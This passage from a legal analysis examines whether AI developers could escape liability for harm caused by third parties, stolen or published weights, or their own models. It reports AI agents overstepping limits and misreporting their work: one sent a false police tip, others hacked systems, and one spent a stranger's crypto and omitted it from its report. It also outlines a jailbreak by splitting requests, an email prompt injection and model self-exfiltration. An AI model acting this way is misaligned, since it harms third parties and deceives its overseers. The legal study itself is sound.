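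In May 2025 a criminal court in Piraeus convicted the ship's master, the manager of the company that owned the ship and the managing director of a clean-up contractor, according to the IOPC Funds (2026). The indictment alleged that they had arranged the sinking to profit from the clean-up, and the court agreed that the motive was financial gain (To Vima's *Greek Court Finds 2017 Oil Tanker Sinking Deliberate*). The court voted four to three, and the defendants have appealed.

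If the convictions stand, the defence would fail because the owning company's manager took part in the sinking. The sinking would still easily meet part of the test. The contractor's director was an outsider, and the people behind the sinking intended the damage, because without pollution there would have been no clean-up to charge for.

The case would be harder if the contractor had secretly bribed two sailors without the master or the owner knowing. Under the British wording, the owner would be liable because sailors are his servants. Under the convention's wording, he could argue that a sailor working for somebody else had become a third party. He would also have to prove who released the oil. Investigators for the public prosecutor concluded that it had escaped through openings that could only have been undone from on board (IOPC Funds (2019)). Unless the owner could identify who on board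 had undone them, he could not show that it was an outsider.

Decisions are probably scarce because victims of oil spills have little reason to fight over the defence. The *Agia Zoni II*'s insurer provided 5.59 million euros, and the oil fund had paid another 16.9 million by March 2026. If the owner had a valid defence, the fund would have to cover the insurer's share too, and the victims would receive much the same amount. The one claimant with a lot at stake is the contractor whose director the court convicted. The fund is withholding payment from that company until the criminal case ends. In an AI convention without a fund, the meaning of "wholly" could decide whether victims received anything, so they would litigate it much harder.

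### Why nuclear operators have no such defence

According to paragraph 79 of the Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary, the Paris Convention makes the operator liable for damage from other people's acts, "whether or not such acts were reasonably foreseeable and avoidable". A court would not have to decide whether a saboteur was an insider, what he intended, or who left a valve unlocked. The operator would be liable whether the saboteur was a dismissed engineer with a working pass or a hacker who was never identified.

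The official reason, that operators can take precautions and victims cannot, is a good argument for making operators pay for attacks that better security would have stopped. It is a weaker argument for attacks that nothing would have stopped, which paragraph 79 also covers. A better justification for covering those is that, if unavoidable attacks were an exception, every operator would claim that the attack had been unavoidable, and victims would have to wait while a court examined the plant's fences, passwords and staffing. The commentary also describes a bargain in which operators take full responsibility for safety but do not face an excessive burden. A liability cap is one way to limit that burden, so the bargain is less favourable to operators in countries that set no cap.

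How well the argument applies to AI depends on who was hurt. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, can screen each request, refuse it, suspend the account or withdraw the model, though it has few of these options for a stolen or published copy. A commuter poisoned by a criminal who had the model's help could not have prevented the harm, but a bank that loses money to hackers often could have, for example by installing a security update it had ignored for a year.

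The oil convention allows a court to reduce compensation if the victim was negligent, but the Paris Convention allows this only for gross negligence or intent. Under the Paris rule, a developer would therefore have to compensate a bank with merely careless security in full, up to the cap.

### A defence for careful operators

Article 8(b) of the 1993 Lugano Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on activities dangerous to the environment, excuses an operator that proves that a third party caused the damage intentionally, "despite safety measures appropriate to the type of dangerous activity in question". The defence is therefore open only to an operator that had such measures in place. Nine states signed the convention but none ratified it, so it has never come into force.

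The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, which is in force, has a similar rule. Under Article 8(3)(a), an operator does not bear the cost of preventing or repairing environmental damage if it proves that a third party caused the damage and that the damage "occurred despite the fact that appropriate safety measures were in place". The third party need not have intended harm, so a careless lorry driver who crashes into a chemical tank would count. The directive gives private victims no right to compensation, so it is a precedent for the wording of the rule but not for how the rule would work in a mass injury claim.

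The important word in both European texts is "despite", which implies that the operator had safety measures and that they did not stop the attack. Neither text contains the word "wholly", which appears in the oil convention. Under the oil convention, an operator whose alarm failed risks losing the defence because the failure may have been part of the cause. Under the Lugano wording, the same operator can succeed if the alarm was suitable for that kind of plant.

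The drawback of the safeguard condition is that the court has to judge the operator's precautions. Britain's alternative to strict liability in 1969 was to keep fault as the test but make the owner prove that he was not at fault. The safeguard condition applies that idea only to attacks by outsiders. According to von Borries, Germany warned the 1969 conference that courts in different countries would understand fault differently. They could likewise disagree about which safety measures are "appropriate".

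CERCLA's third-party defence combines both approaches. The defendant must prove that the outsider was the sole cause, and that the defendant itself took due care and precautions against what outsiders might foreseeably do. An AI convention that copied it would give developers a very narrow defence, though a careful developer facing a truly novel attack might succeed.

### Outsiders' crimes in AI law

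Lawmakers have started to choose between these positions for AI, and New York's legislature has changed its position more than once. The state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under an early print of the bill, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a user who builds a weapon, counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it.

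The version that the governor signed in December 2025 was more favourable to developers. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable (DLA Piper, 2025). The signed version also required that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This condition resembles the Lugano clause, except that the Lugano clause makes the operator prove that its precautions were good enough.

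Neither test will take effect, because the legislature replaced the Act's whole text in 2026. The new version drops the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" language (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The Act now concerns foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, including by giving expert help with a weapon. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm.

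Victims cannot sue under the Act. They would have to sue under ordinary law, which the Act does not change. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident or to follow the company's own safety framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's abandoned wording is still useful to treaty drafters, but no court will ever test it in a compensation claim.

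The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, does deal with compensation. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability by arguing that a third party also helped to cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. But the victim must first show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a developer with adequate safeguards is not liable and needs no defence. The directive therefore has roughly the same effect as the Lugano clause, except that it puts the burden of proof on the victim and eases that burden with disclosure duties and presumptions.

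The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has published model bills of both kinds. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* makes safeguards a factor in deciding whether a model is defective. A court would consider whether refusals and filters were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention" and whether sufficiently independent testers had tried to break them. The developer would have to keep its records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against it.

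The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, however good the safeguards were. It applies once a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's July summary, gives help with a bioweapon as an example, so the drafters plainly had misuse in mind.

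The bill does not, however, expressly rule out a user's crime as a defence. The harm must still be "caused by" the model, and a developer could argue that the criminal caused it instead. Courts have disagreed about that argument in other strict liability cases. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a basin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the Privy Council excused the landlord because the flood was a stranger's malicious act. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings more than two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court still held the companies that stored the explosives liable.

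The Alaskan case is the better guide to the ARCH Act, because the bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and the summary compares it to storing explosives. An American court could still decide otherwise, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding one sentence modelled on paragraph 79.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a national AI framework recommending that Congress stop states from "penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Lowenstein Sandler, *The Trump AI National Policy Framework*, 2026; see also Gabrielle Tran, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, 2026). The framework does not itself change any state's law.

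Lawyers disagree somewhat about what such a shield would cover. Lowenstein Sandler thinks it would block private lawsuits, though perhaps not where the model failed to work as designed. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* stresses that the framework would not grant full immunity, because states would keep their generally applicable laws. It is also unclear whether ordering a company to compensate a victim counts as "penalizing" it.

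Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposal to the legal protection of American gun makers. The 2005 gun law contains an exception for defective designs, but greatly narrows it by treating a deliberate, criminal firing of the gun as the sole legal cause of the injury. A similar provision for AI would decide in advance that the user "wholly" caused the damage, however poor the developer's safeguards were.

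Some members of Congress disagree with the White House. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would create a federal liability framework and a duty of care for chatbot developers, according to Latham & Watkins. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described another bill to override state AI laws. An American delegation negotiating an AI convention could have very different instructions depending on which side prevailed.

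### A user who defeats a hosted model's safeguards

Suppose a technician dismissed by a regional water company decides to poison its customers. He asks a hosted model for help, and it refuses. He opens a new account, poses as a safety inspector and splits the work into requests that each look harmless. The hackers who misused Claude in 2025 also posed as security testers. The model helps him break into the company's control system. He alters the water treatment, and 120 people die. The victims can prove that he would not have succeeded without the model.

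In one version, the developer's monitoring software flagged the account nine days before the attack, but nobody read the alert. In the other, the software flagged nothing, and outside testers had spent months attacking the safeguards without finding this trick.

| Rule | Alert ignored | No alert, well-tested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Oil convention | developer liable | probably liable, but open to argument |
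| Paris Convention | liable | liable |
| Lugano Convention | liable | excused |
| EU Product Liability Directive | liable if the victims prove a defect | probably not liable |
| New York's 2025 test | the harm counts as the developer's | probably does not count |
| ARCH Act | liable | liable, unless the crime breaks the causal link |

The ignored alert is like the unlocked tap. Somebody at the company could have closed the account days before the deaths, so the technician did not wholly cause them. Nor could a developer call its measures appropriate when nobody was reading the alerts.

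If there was no alert, the result under an oil-type clause depends on whether a defeated safeguard counts as a contribution by the developer. The developer would argue that it does not, because a burglar who picks a good lock is the whole cause of the burglary, and the householder is not to blame for not having bought a better one. Relying on the *Tsesis*, the developer could also argue that merely running the model is no more a contribution than sailing a tanker along a charted channel.

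The victims have two good replies. First, the model did what its developer had tried to train it not to do, whereas the tanker did nothing unusual. Second, the model did some of the attacker's work, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign, unlike a picked lock, which only lets the burglar in.

The burden of proof also favours the victims, because the developer would have to show that no failing of its own contributed. The developer would probably block the trick soon after the attack, and the victims would then ask why it had not done so earlier. American federal courts do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence or of a defect, but courts elsewhere may give it weight. Outside testing would help the developer, though months of failed attempts by testers would show only that the trick was hard to find.

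A failed safeguard does not automatically defeat the defence that the damage was "wholly" the user's doing, but a developer that hosts its own model would probably lose most such cases. Its best chance would be a case where the model added almost nothing, for instance because the user could have copied the same instructions from a public manual. But then the victims might well fail to prove that the model caused their loss, and the developer would not need the defence. The main danger for victims is that a court follows the Second Circuit's reasoning about the World Trade Center dust and treats a determined criminal, like a tornado, as a cause that overwhelms all others.

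The Lugano clause is clearer because it requires the safeguards to have been appropriate, even if they failed. For a chemical plant, a court can compare the operator's fences and valves with official standards and the practice of other plants. AI has fewer settled standards. New York requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves much of its content to them. If following that framework were enough to make safeguards "appropriate", the company with the least demanding framework would find the defence easiest to prove. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill guards against this by providing that keeping up with the state of the art does not in itself clear a developer of liability.

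A trial about safeguards would also have to examine how they work, and those details could help the next attacker. A court could hear that evidence in private, but the victims' experts would still need to see it. Under the Paris rule, nobody would have to produce that evidence to establish liability.

Under New York's 2025 test, the developer could hardly call the technician's conduct unforeseeable, because it had trained the model to refuse this kind of request. The parties would dispute whether better precautions could reasonably have prevented the attack. The developer would lose on the ignored alert but could well win on the undiscovered trick.

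Under the White House's proposed shield, the developer would seem to be protected in both versions, because the technician's conduct was plainly unlawful. On Lowenstein Sandler's reading, though, the developer might still be liable if the model did not function as designed. This model was designed to refuse but complied, so a jury could find that it had malfunctioned even though its safeguards were the best available. A rival that had never trained its model to refuse anything could argue that its model had worked as designed, and so keep its protection.

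## Stolen models, published models and AI acting on its own

The technician who poisoned the water supply had to get past a developer that could refuse his requests and close his account. A developer loses those controls once a copy of the model's weights is on somebody else's computers. The negotiators of the liability treaties were not thinking of software, but those who worked on the nuclear treaties planned for dangerous material leaving its operator's possession.

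### The nuclear rule on stolen material

If fuel stolen from a nuclear plant later injures people, the plant's operator is liable, unless another operator had already taken over the liability. The Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary applies the same rule to fuel or waste that an operator has lost, abandoned or thrown overboard.

The commentary gives no reason for this, but a related rule suggests one. An operator that ships fuel to a country outside the Paris Convention stays liable until somebody unloads it there, because the convention cannot bind people beyond its members' jurisdiction. Victims would also struggle to get compensation from a thief, because they may never find him and he will not have insurance.

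That reasoning applies well to stolen weights, since the developer is easy to find and was in a position to guard them. The details fit less well, because stolen fuel is missing from the store, while a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and the developer may not notice for months. Police who recover one copy also cannot know how many others exist.

Copying also complicates the liability cap, which applies to each incident. The commentary treats a series of occurrences with the same origin as one incident, such as a radiation leak that stops and starts. Suppose a thief sells copies of a model to twenty gangs, each gang does 500 million euros of damage, and the cap is 700 million. If each attack is a separate incident, the developer owes all 10 billion. If the theft is the common origin, the developer owes 700 million, and victims get seven cents for each euro they lost.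 A court might decide that the attacks are separate incidents because the gangs acted separately, but then one theft could produce any number of liabilities, each up to the full cap, which few insurers would cover.

A thief can also alter the model. Plutonium stays radioactive whatever its shape, so the nuclear rule needs no test for how much of the danger came from the plant. With AI, the developer's contribution to the danger varies. If the thief only removes the model's refusals, the dangerous ability is still the developer's work. If the thief trains the model for months on data about viruses and the harm comes from what it learned then, the developer contributed much less. A rule that copied the nuclear one word for word would make the developer equally liable in both cases.

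The nuclear treaties are also written for material that is in one place at a time. Once fuel is inside another operator's plant, only that operator is liable. The same rule for AI would release a developer from liability as soon as a rival company loaded the stolen weights into its own data centre, even if the rival was in a country where no victim could sue it. Developers also often keep their weights on rented servers, so a cloud company could be the "last operator" when the weights are stolen. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act avoids that result by exempting companies that only supply computing and hosting.

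The 1963 Vienna Convention bars claims brought more than twenty years after a theft. A stolen model may stop mattering much sooner, even though its weights do not decay, because a criminal does not need it once an equally capable one is free to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think freely downloadable models are helping China to close its gap with the United States. After a few years, the victims might be unable to show that the theft had made any difference.

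A company can copy a model without taking its weights by distilling it, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. American security agencies have accused six Chinese firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The nuclear rule would not apply, because nobody took any material, but the ARCH Act might. It makes the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly liable, and the chain includes the developer of any model that the first was distilled from. The bill does not require that developer to have consented, so Anthropic could share liability for a Chinese model distilled from Claude against its wishes, unless a court found its contribution too remote.

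### How well developers protect their weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a government has made its top hacking target, as a speaker explains in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

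The leading developers seem to be around the middle of the scale. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that RAND had assessed both OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had not had access to its internal systems. Other outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, and the FAR.AI speaker guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3.

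Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than any of these estimates. As Faisal recounts, the company's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders and the most capable government hackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could keep them out.

A developer that had written this would find it hard to rely on a third-party-intent clause. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model, an officer privately sells a copy, and extortionists use it to shut down a chain of dialysis clinics. The extortionists intended the damage, but an oil-type clause applies only if they "wholly" caused it. The victims would quote the developer's own report to argue that weak security was part of the cause. A war clause would not help the developer either, because stealing software in peacetime is not an act of hostilities, just as the 2025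 espionage campaign was not.

The Lugano wording gives the developer a better argument, which is that its security was "appropriate" because nobody in the industry had anything better. Courts do not always accept this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Hardly any tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the Second Circuit held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

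But radios were cheap and already on sale. If nobody yet knows how to stop a determined government from stealing a model, a developer can fairly say it neglected no available precaution. The victims would reply that the developer could have waited to build a model so worth stealing. The outcome would depend on whether "safety measures" include a decision not to go ahead, and neither European text settles that.

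### Models that the developer published

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, inspect, run or retrain. The developer releases the weights voluntarily, but cannot recall the copies afterwards or see what people do with them.

Under an oil-type clause, the parties would dispute whether publishing the model contributed to a later crime. A developer would argue that it no more caused the crime than the publisher of a chemistry textbook causes a poisoning. It would add that the criminal had to remove the safeguards before the model would help him, and would rely on the *Tsesis* to argue that publishing software is an ordinary, lawful activity.

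The victims would rely on *Empress*, the case about the unlocked tap on a diesel tank. People regularly post versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse anything, and the victims would argue that a developer should expect this, just as the owner of a diesel tank should expect vandals. They would add that a model, unlike a textbook, can answer a poisoner's questions when his first attempt fails.

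For a highly capable model, the victims have the better argument, because the developer deliberately gave up the means of stopping the crime. But if a court fully accepted this argument, no open-weight developer could use the defence, since every misuse of a published model starts with publication. A court might instead look for something wrong with the particular release, which would be easy to find if the developer had published the model after its tests showed that it gave real help with nerve agents.

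The Paris Convention stops applying to radioisotopes for medicine, industry or research once they are finished and outside the plant. An open-weight developer might cite this exclusion as a precedent. The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that these isotopes are excluded because they carry little possibility of catastrophe and ordinary insurers cover them. That reasoning might justify excluding a small translation model, but it would not justify excluding a model that can help somebody poison a city.

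The closer comparison for a published model is abandoned waste, where the operator gave up control on purpose but is still liable. A licence that made each downloader responsible would probably not change this. For fuel in transit, the Paris Convention lets liability pass only to another operator with a direct economic interest in the fuel, a rule that would exclude an anonymous downloader with no insurance.

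Under a safeguard-conditioned clause, which allows the defence only if the developer took appropriate safety measures, the outcome for a published model could depend on how the court defines "appropriate". After publication the developer has no accounts to monitor, so its only safety measures are those it took beforehand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. These may be enough if the court considers what is appropriate when publishing models in general. But if it considers what is appropriate for a model this dangerous, it may decide that the developer should have kept the weights private, and the developer would then have no defence however carefully it prepared.

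### The ARCH Act's five-year rule

The ARCH Act makes developers who publish their weights liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from models that other people derive from those weights. If a company publishes a model in March 2027 and a gang uses a retrained version in a gas attack in January 2032, the company is liable, provided that such an attack was reasonably foreseeable. The company would not be liable for the same attack in April 2032, because the five years would have ended.

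Foreseeability should be easy to prove when the company's own tests had revealed the danger. A company that skipped the tests could still be liable, because the bill's standard is what was reasonably foreseeable, not what the company foresaw. But its victims would have fewer documents to rely on.

The person who retrained the model would usually not be liable under the bill. The bill covers only companies that have conducted a training run above the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and ordinary retraining needs far fewer. Once the five years are over, it may be possible to sue only under ordinary law.

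The time limit makes practical sense because a developer cannot withdraw a published model, and an insurer can price a risk more easily if it has an end date. Five years is short, though, compared with the Vienna Convention's twenty years for stolen or abandoned material.

The five-year rule also produces an odd result alongside the bill's general rule, which makes a frontier developer liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no five-year limit and no mention of foreseeability. Read literally, the bill treats a company whose secured weights were stolen more harshly than one that published its weights. The company that was robbed could argue that the thief broke the chain of causation, but the company that published could make a similar argument. An AI convention that borrowed the five-year rule would need a matching limit for theft, or it would give developers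 a reason to publish models they cannot protect.

### Planted instructions

Many companies now use AI agents to read email, book transport or pay suppliers. An outsider can sometimes misdirect an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

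Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to manage its refrigerated lorries. A competitor hides an instruction in an email, the agent cancels a delivery of vaccines, and the clinics expecting it have to turn patients away. The competitor is a third party and intended to cause damage. But the model followed an instruction in a stranger's email as if it came from its user, which looks like a flaw in the model, so the developer would probably lose under an oil-type clause.

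The developer could lose even if its model was as resistant to such tricks as any on the market. The freight company might have carelessly let the agent cancel deliveries without asking anyone. Because the company did not act "with intent to cause damage", the damage would not have been caused wholly by someone who intended it. The clinics could claim in full from the developer, but the freight company's negligence would reduce its own claim.

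The defence would fail for a simpler reason if a prankster had posted the instruction on a public forum to see whether any agent would obey. He would have been reckless but would not have intended damage, so the Lugano wording would not help the developer either. A developer with appropriate safeguards could still rely on a clause modelled on the EU's environmental directive, which does not require intent.

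### Employees and contractors

Whether a saboteur is a third party depends on who counts as the operator under the convention. The table is based on the British version of the oil clause, which doesn't treat the operator's own servants and agents as third parties.

| Who caused the damage | If the developer is the operator | If the company using the model is the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who planted instructions | third party | third party |
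| Developer's employee | not a third party | third party |
| Employee of the company using the model | third party | not a third party |
| Worker at a firm the developer hired | probably a third party | third party |

The developer's defence is strongest when a customer's employee is to blame. If a hospital administrator with full access, acting out of spite, orders an agent to delete patient records, the agent has done what an authorised user told it to do. The victims could still argue that it should have asked for confirmation before deleting so much.

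Contractors are a weak point in the British wording. Developers hire outside firms to prepare training data, and a worker there could slip in examples that teach the model to write insecure software. That worker is probably not the developer's servant or agent, so a developer could improve its legal position by moving sensitive work out of the company, when a liability convention should encourage the opposite. The convention could avoid this by following CERCLA and excluding from the defence acts by outsiders in connection with a contract with the defendant.

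Under a nuclear-type clause, the developer would pay in every row of the table where it is the operator. It could then try to recover the money from the saboteur, but it could sue the saboteur's employer only if a contract allowed it. The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that suing the employer would defeat the purpose of channelling. An AI developer would usually be left with a claim against one person with very little money, so it would have good reason to negotiate such contracts before giving outsiders access to its training data.

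### Harm that nobody intended

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder without being asked to. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, and one page had a tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

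The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed.

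Other cases in 2026 were more serious. In July, during a test, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI models asked to look up public data also broke into live systems and took records that were not public (Kovacs, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, 2026). When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

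If an incident like these caused serious damage, no human would have intended it. A developer relying on an oil-type clause might then try to argue that the AI system itself was the third party, because it had ignored its instructions, chosen its own methods and done something its developer would have forbidden, much as a malicious outsider might.

The argument that an AI system can be a "third party" is poor. The oil convention defines a "person" as an individual, a partnership or a public or private body, and nothing suggests that its drafters meant a "third party" to be anything else. An AI system cannot own property or appear in court, so treating it as the third party would leave victims with a wrongdoer they could not sue. An AI convention would also exist to cover the dangers of these same systems. A shipowner cannot blame the ship when its steering gear jams. If developers could blame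 their models, the defence would be widest for the models that are hardest to control.

Even if a court accepted the comparison to a person, an agent that carries out tasks for a company most resembles an employee, and the British wording would deny the defence for an employee's acts.

The evidence of intent is also weak. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around obstacles when it could not complete a task as given (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). That is closer to the thief who spills oil while stealing it than to a saboteur. In an experiment in Anthropic's September assessment of earlier hacking incidents, Mythos 5 continued an attack even after acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. In a person, that would be recklessness, not intent. Kovacs describes an OpenAI model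 that spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. A person who did the same might be hiding the payment, but that would not show a wish to cause damage.

Even if a system did intend to cause damage, it would not have caused it alone, because somebody trained it and connected it to the internet. In the Philadelphia case, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In the British test, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The testers did not intend any damage either, which would count against a developer's attempt to blame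 them.

Section 4 of the ARCH Act expressly bars a developer from defending itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had "characteristics of intelligence, understanding, or intent". According to the bill's findings, every catastrophic harm from an AI model results from decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it. Section 4 deals only with the model's own behaviour, so it would not stop a developer from blaming a human criminal.

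If no third party was involved, the developer would be liable for unintended harm under an oil-type clause, a nuclear-type clause or the Lugano wording. The victims' main difficulty would be finding out what had happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had written the tip until Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. A company that loses data to a runaway agent may blame ordinary hackers and never learn that it has a claim.

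The most difficult case would be a model that copied its own weights to servers outside the developer's control and kept running there. After a year, the developer might have no more influence over that copy than over a stolen one. Under the nuclear rule, the developer would still clearly be liable as the last operator, because the rule covers lost material as well as stolen material. It would not matter whether the model had left by itself or with somebody's help.

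## How much catastrophic AI risk each set of defences would exclude

Under every clause considered so far, a developer would be liable for damage caused by its runaway model but could avoid liability for a wartime cyberattack. How much each result matters depends on how likely that kind of catastrophe is. The evidence on this is limited, and the most easily quoted figures measure something else.

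### How catastrophic risk divides by cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the closest thing to an official account of AI risk. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. Malicious use means intentionally using AI to cause harm (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). It includes cyberattacks and biological risks, while malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

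These categories don't measure how large each risk is. According to the report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, malicious use "remains difficult to assess" because there is no systematic data on how common or severe it is. The categories also omit some distinctions that matter for liability. A lone poisoner and a foreign army both count as malicious users, but a war clause could excuse the developer only for what the army did.

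Other researchers categorize the risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several schemes and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One scheme separates weaponization by criminals from weaponization by states, which is close to the division a treaty drafter would want, but it doesn't estimate how much of the risk each type accounts for.

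In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe an MIT database of 1,725 risks they collected from 74 published frameworks. They recorded the cause of each risk where its description allowed. They classed 35 percent of the risks as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional, with the rest unclear. They attributed 42 percent to AI systems and 38 percent to humans.

Those figures count listed risks, so they do not show that a third-party-intent clause would exclude about a third of AI risk. If forty papers mention fraud and one mentions an engineered epidemic, fraud gets forty entries, but that does not make it forty times as likely or as deadly. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not capture likelihood or severity.

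"Intentional" also has a wider meaning in the database than in the oil convention. It covers any outcome that somebody or something expected while pursuing a goal. An AI system deceiving its user to achieve its own goal would count as intentional, as would a company selling a product it knew would do harm. The clause would not excuse the developer in either case, because neither the system nor the company is an outsider.

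A count by subject avoids that second problem. In an earlier edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), misuse made up 16 percent of the entries and failures or limitations of AI systems made up 26 percent. Among the more catastrophic subjects, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 5 percent, and AI pursuing its own goals made up 7 percent. Researchers evidently write about both, but these shares don't measure how often either will happen.

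Counts of actual incidents are not much better. The same edition mentions a separate database of more than 3,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Most everyday incidents are small, but the defences matter most in rare disasters, which could have a quite different mix of causes.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about the probability of harm from AI. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and participants saw one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

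The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for five of the 24 risks. The last column, which shows how the defences would apply to the survey's categories, is not part of the survey.

| Risk | No new AI safeguards | Cost-effective safeguards | Could a defence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | only if people used them in an attack or a war |
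| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | yes |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | no |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | no |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | no |

The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, so it is unclear whether the specialists thought deliberate attacks were more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI with goals of its own. Safeguards lower both estimates by a little under half, so their ratio stays about the same.

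The rows should not be added together, because the same engineered epidemic could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, and the survey had no question about the likelihood of at least one catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" is the most awkward category for a lawyer because it includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. Saeri and colleagues note that "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools.

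The absolute figures may well be too high, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do, and some of these participants had volunteered. This matters less when comparing causes if the participants exaggerated each risk to a similar degree.

Another survey covered much smaller disasters and produced a different ranking. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a poll from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 70 percent.

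The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization.

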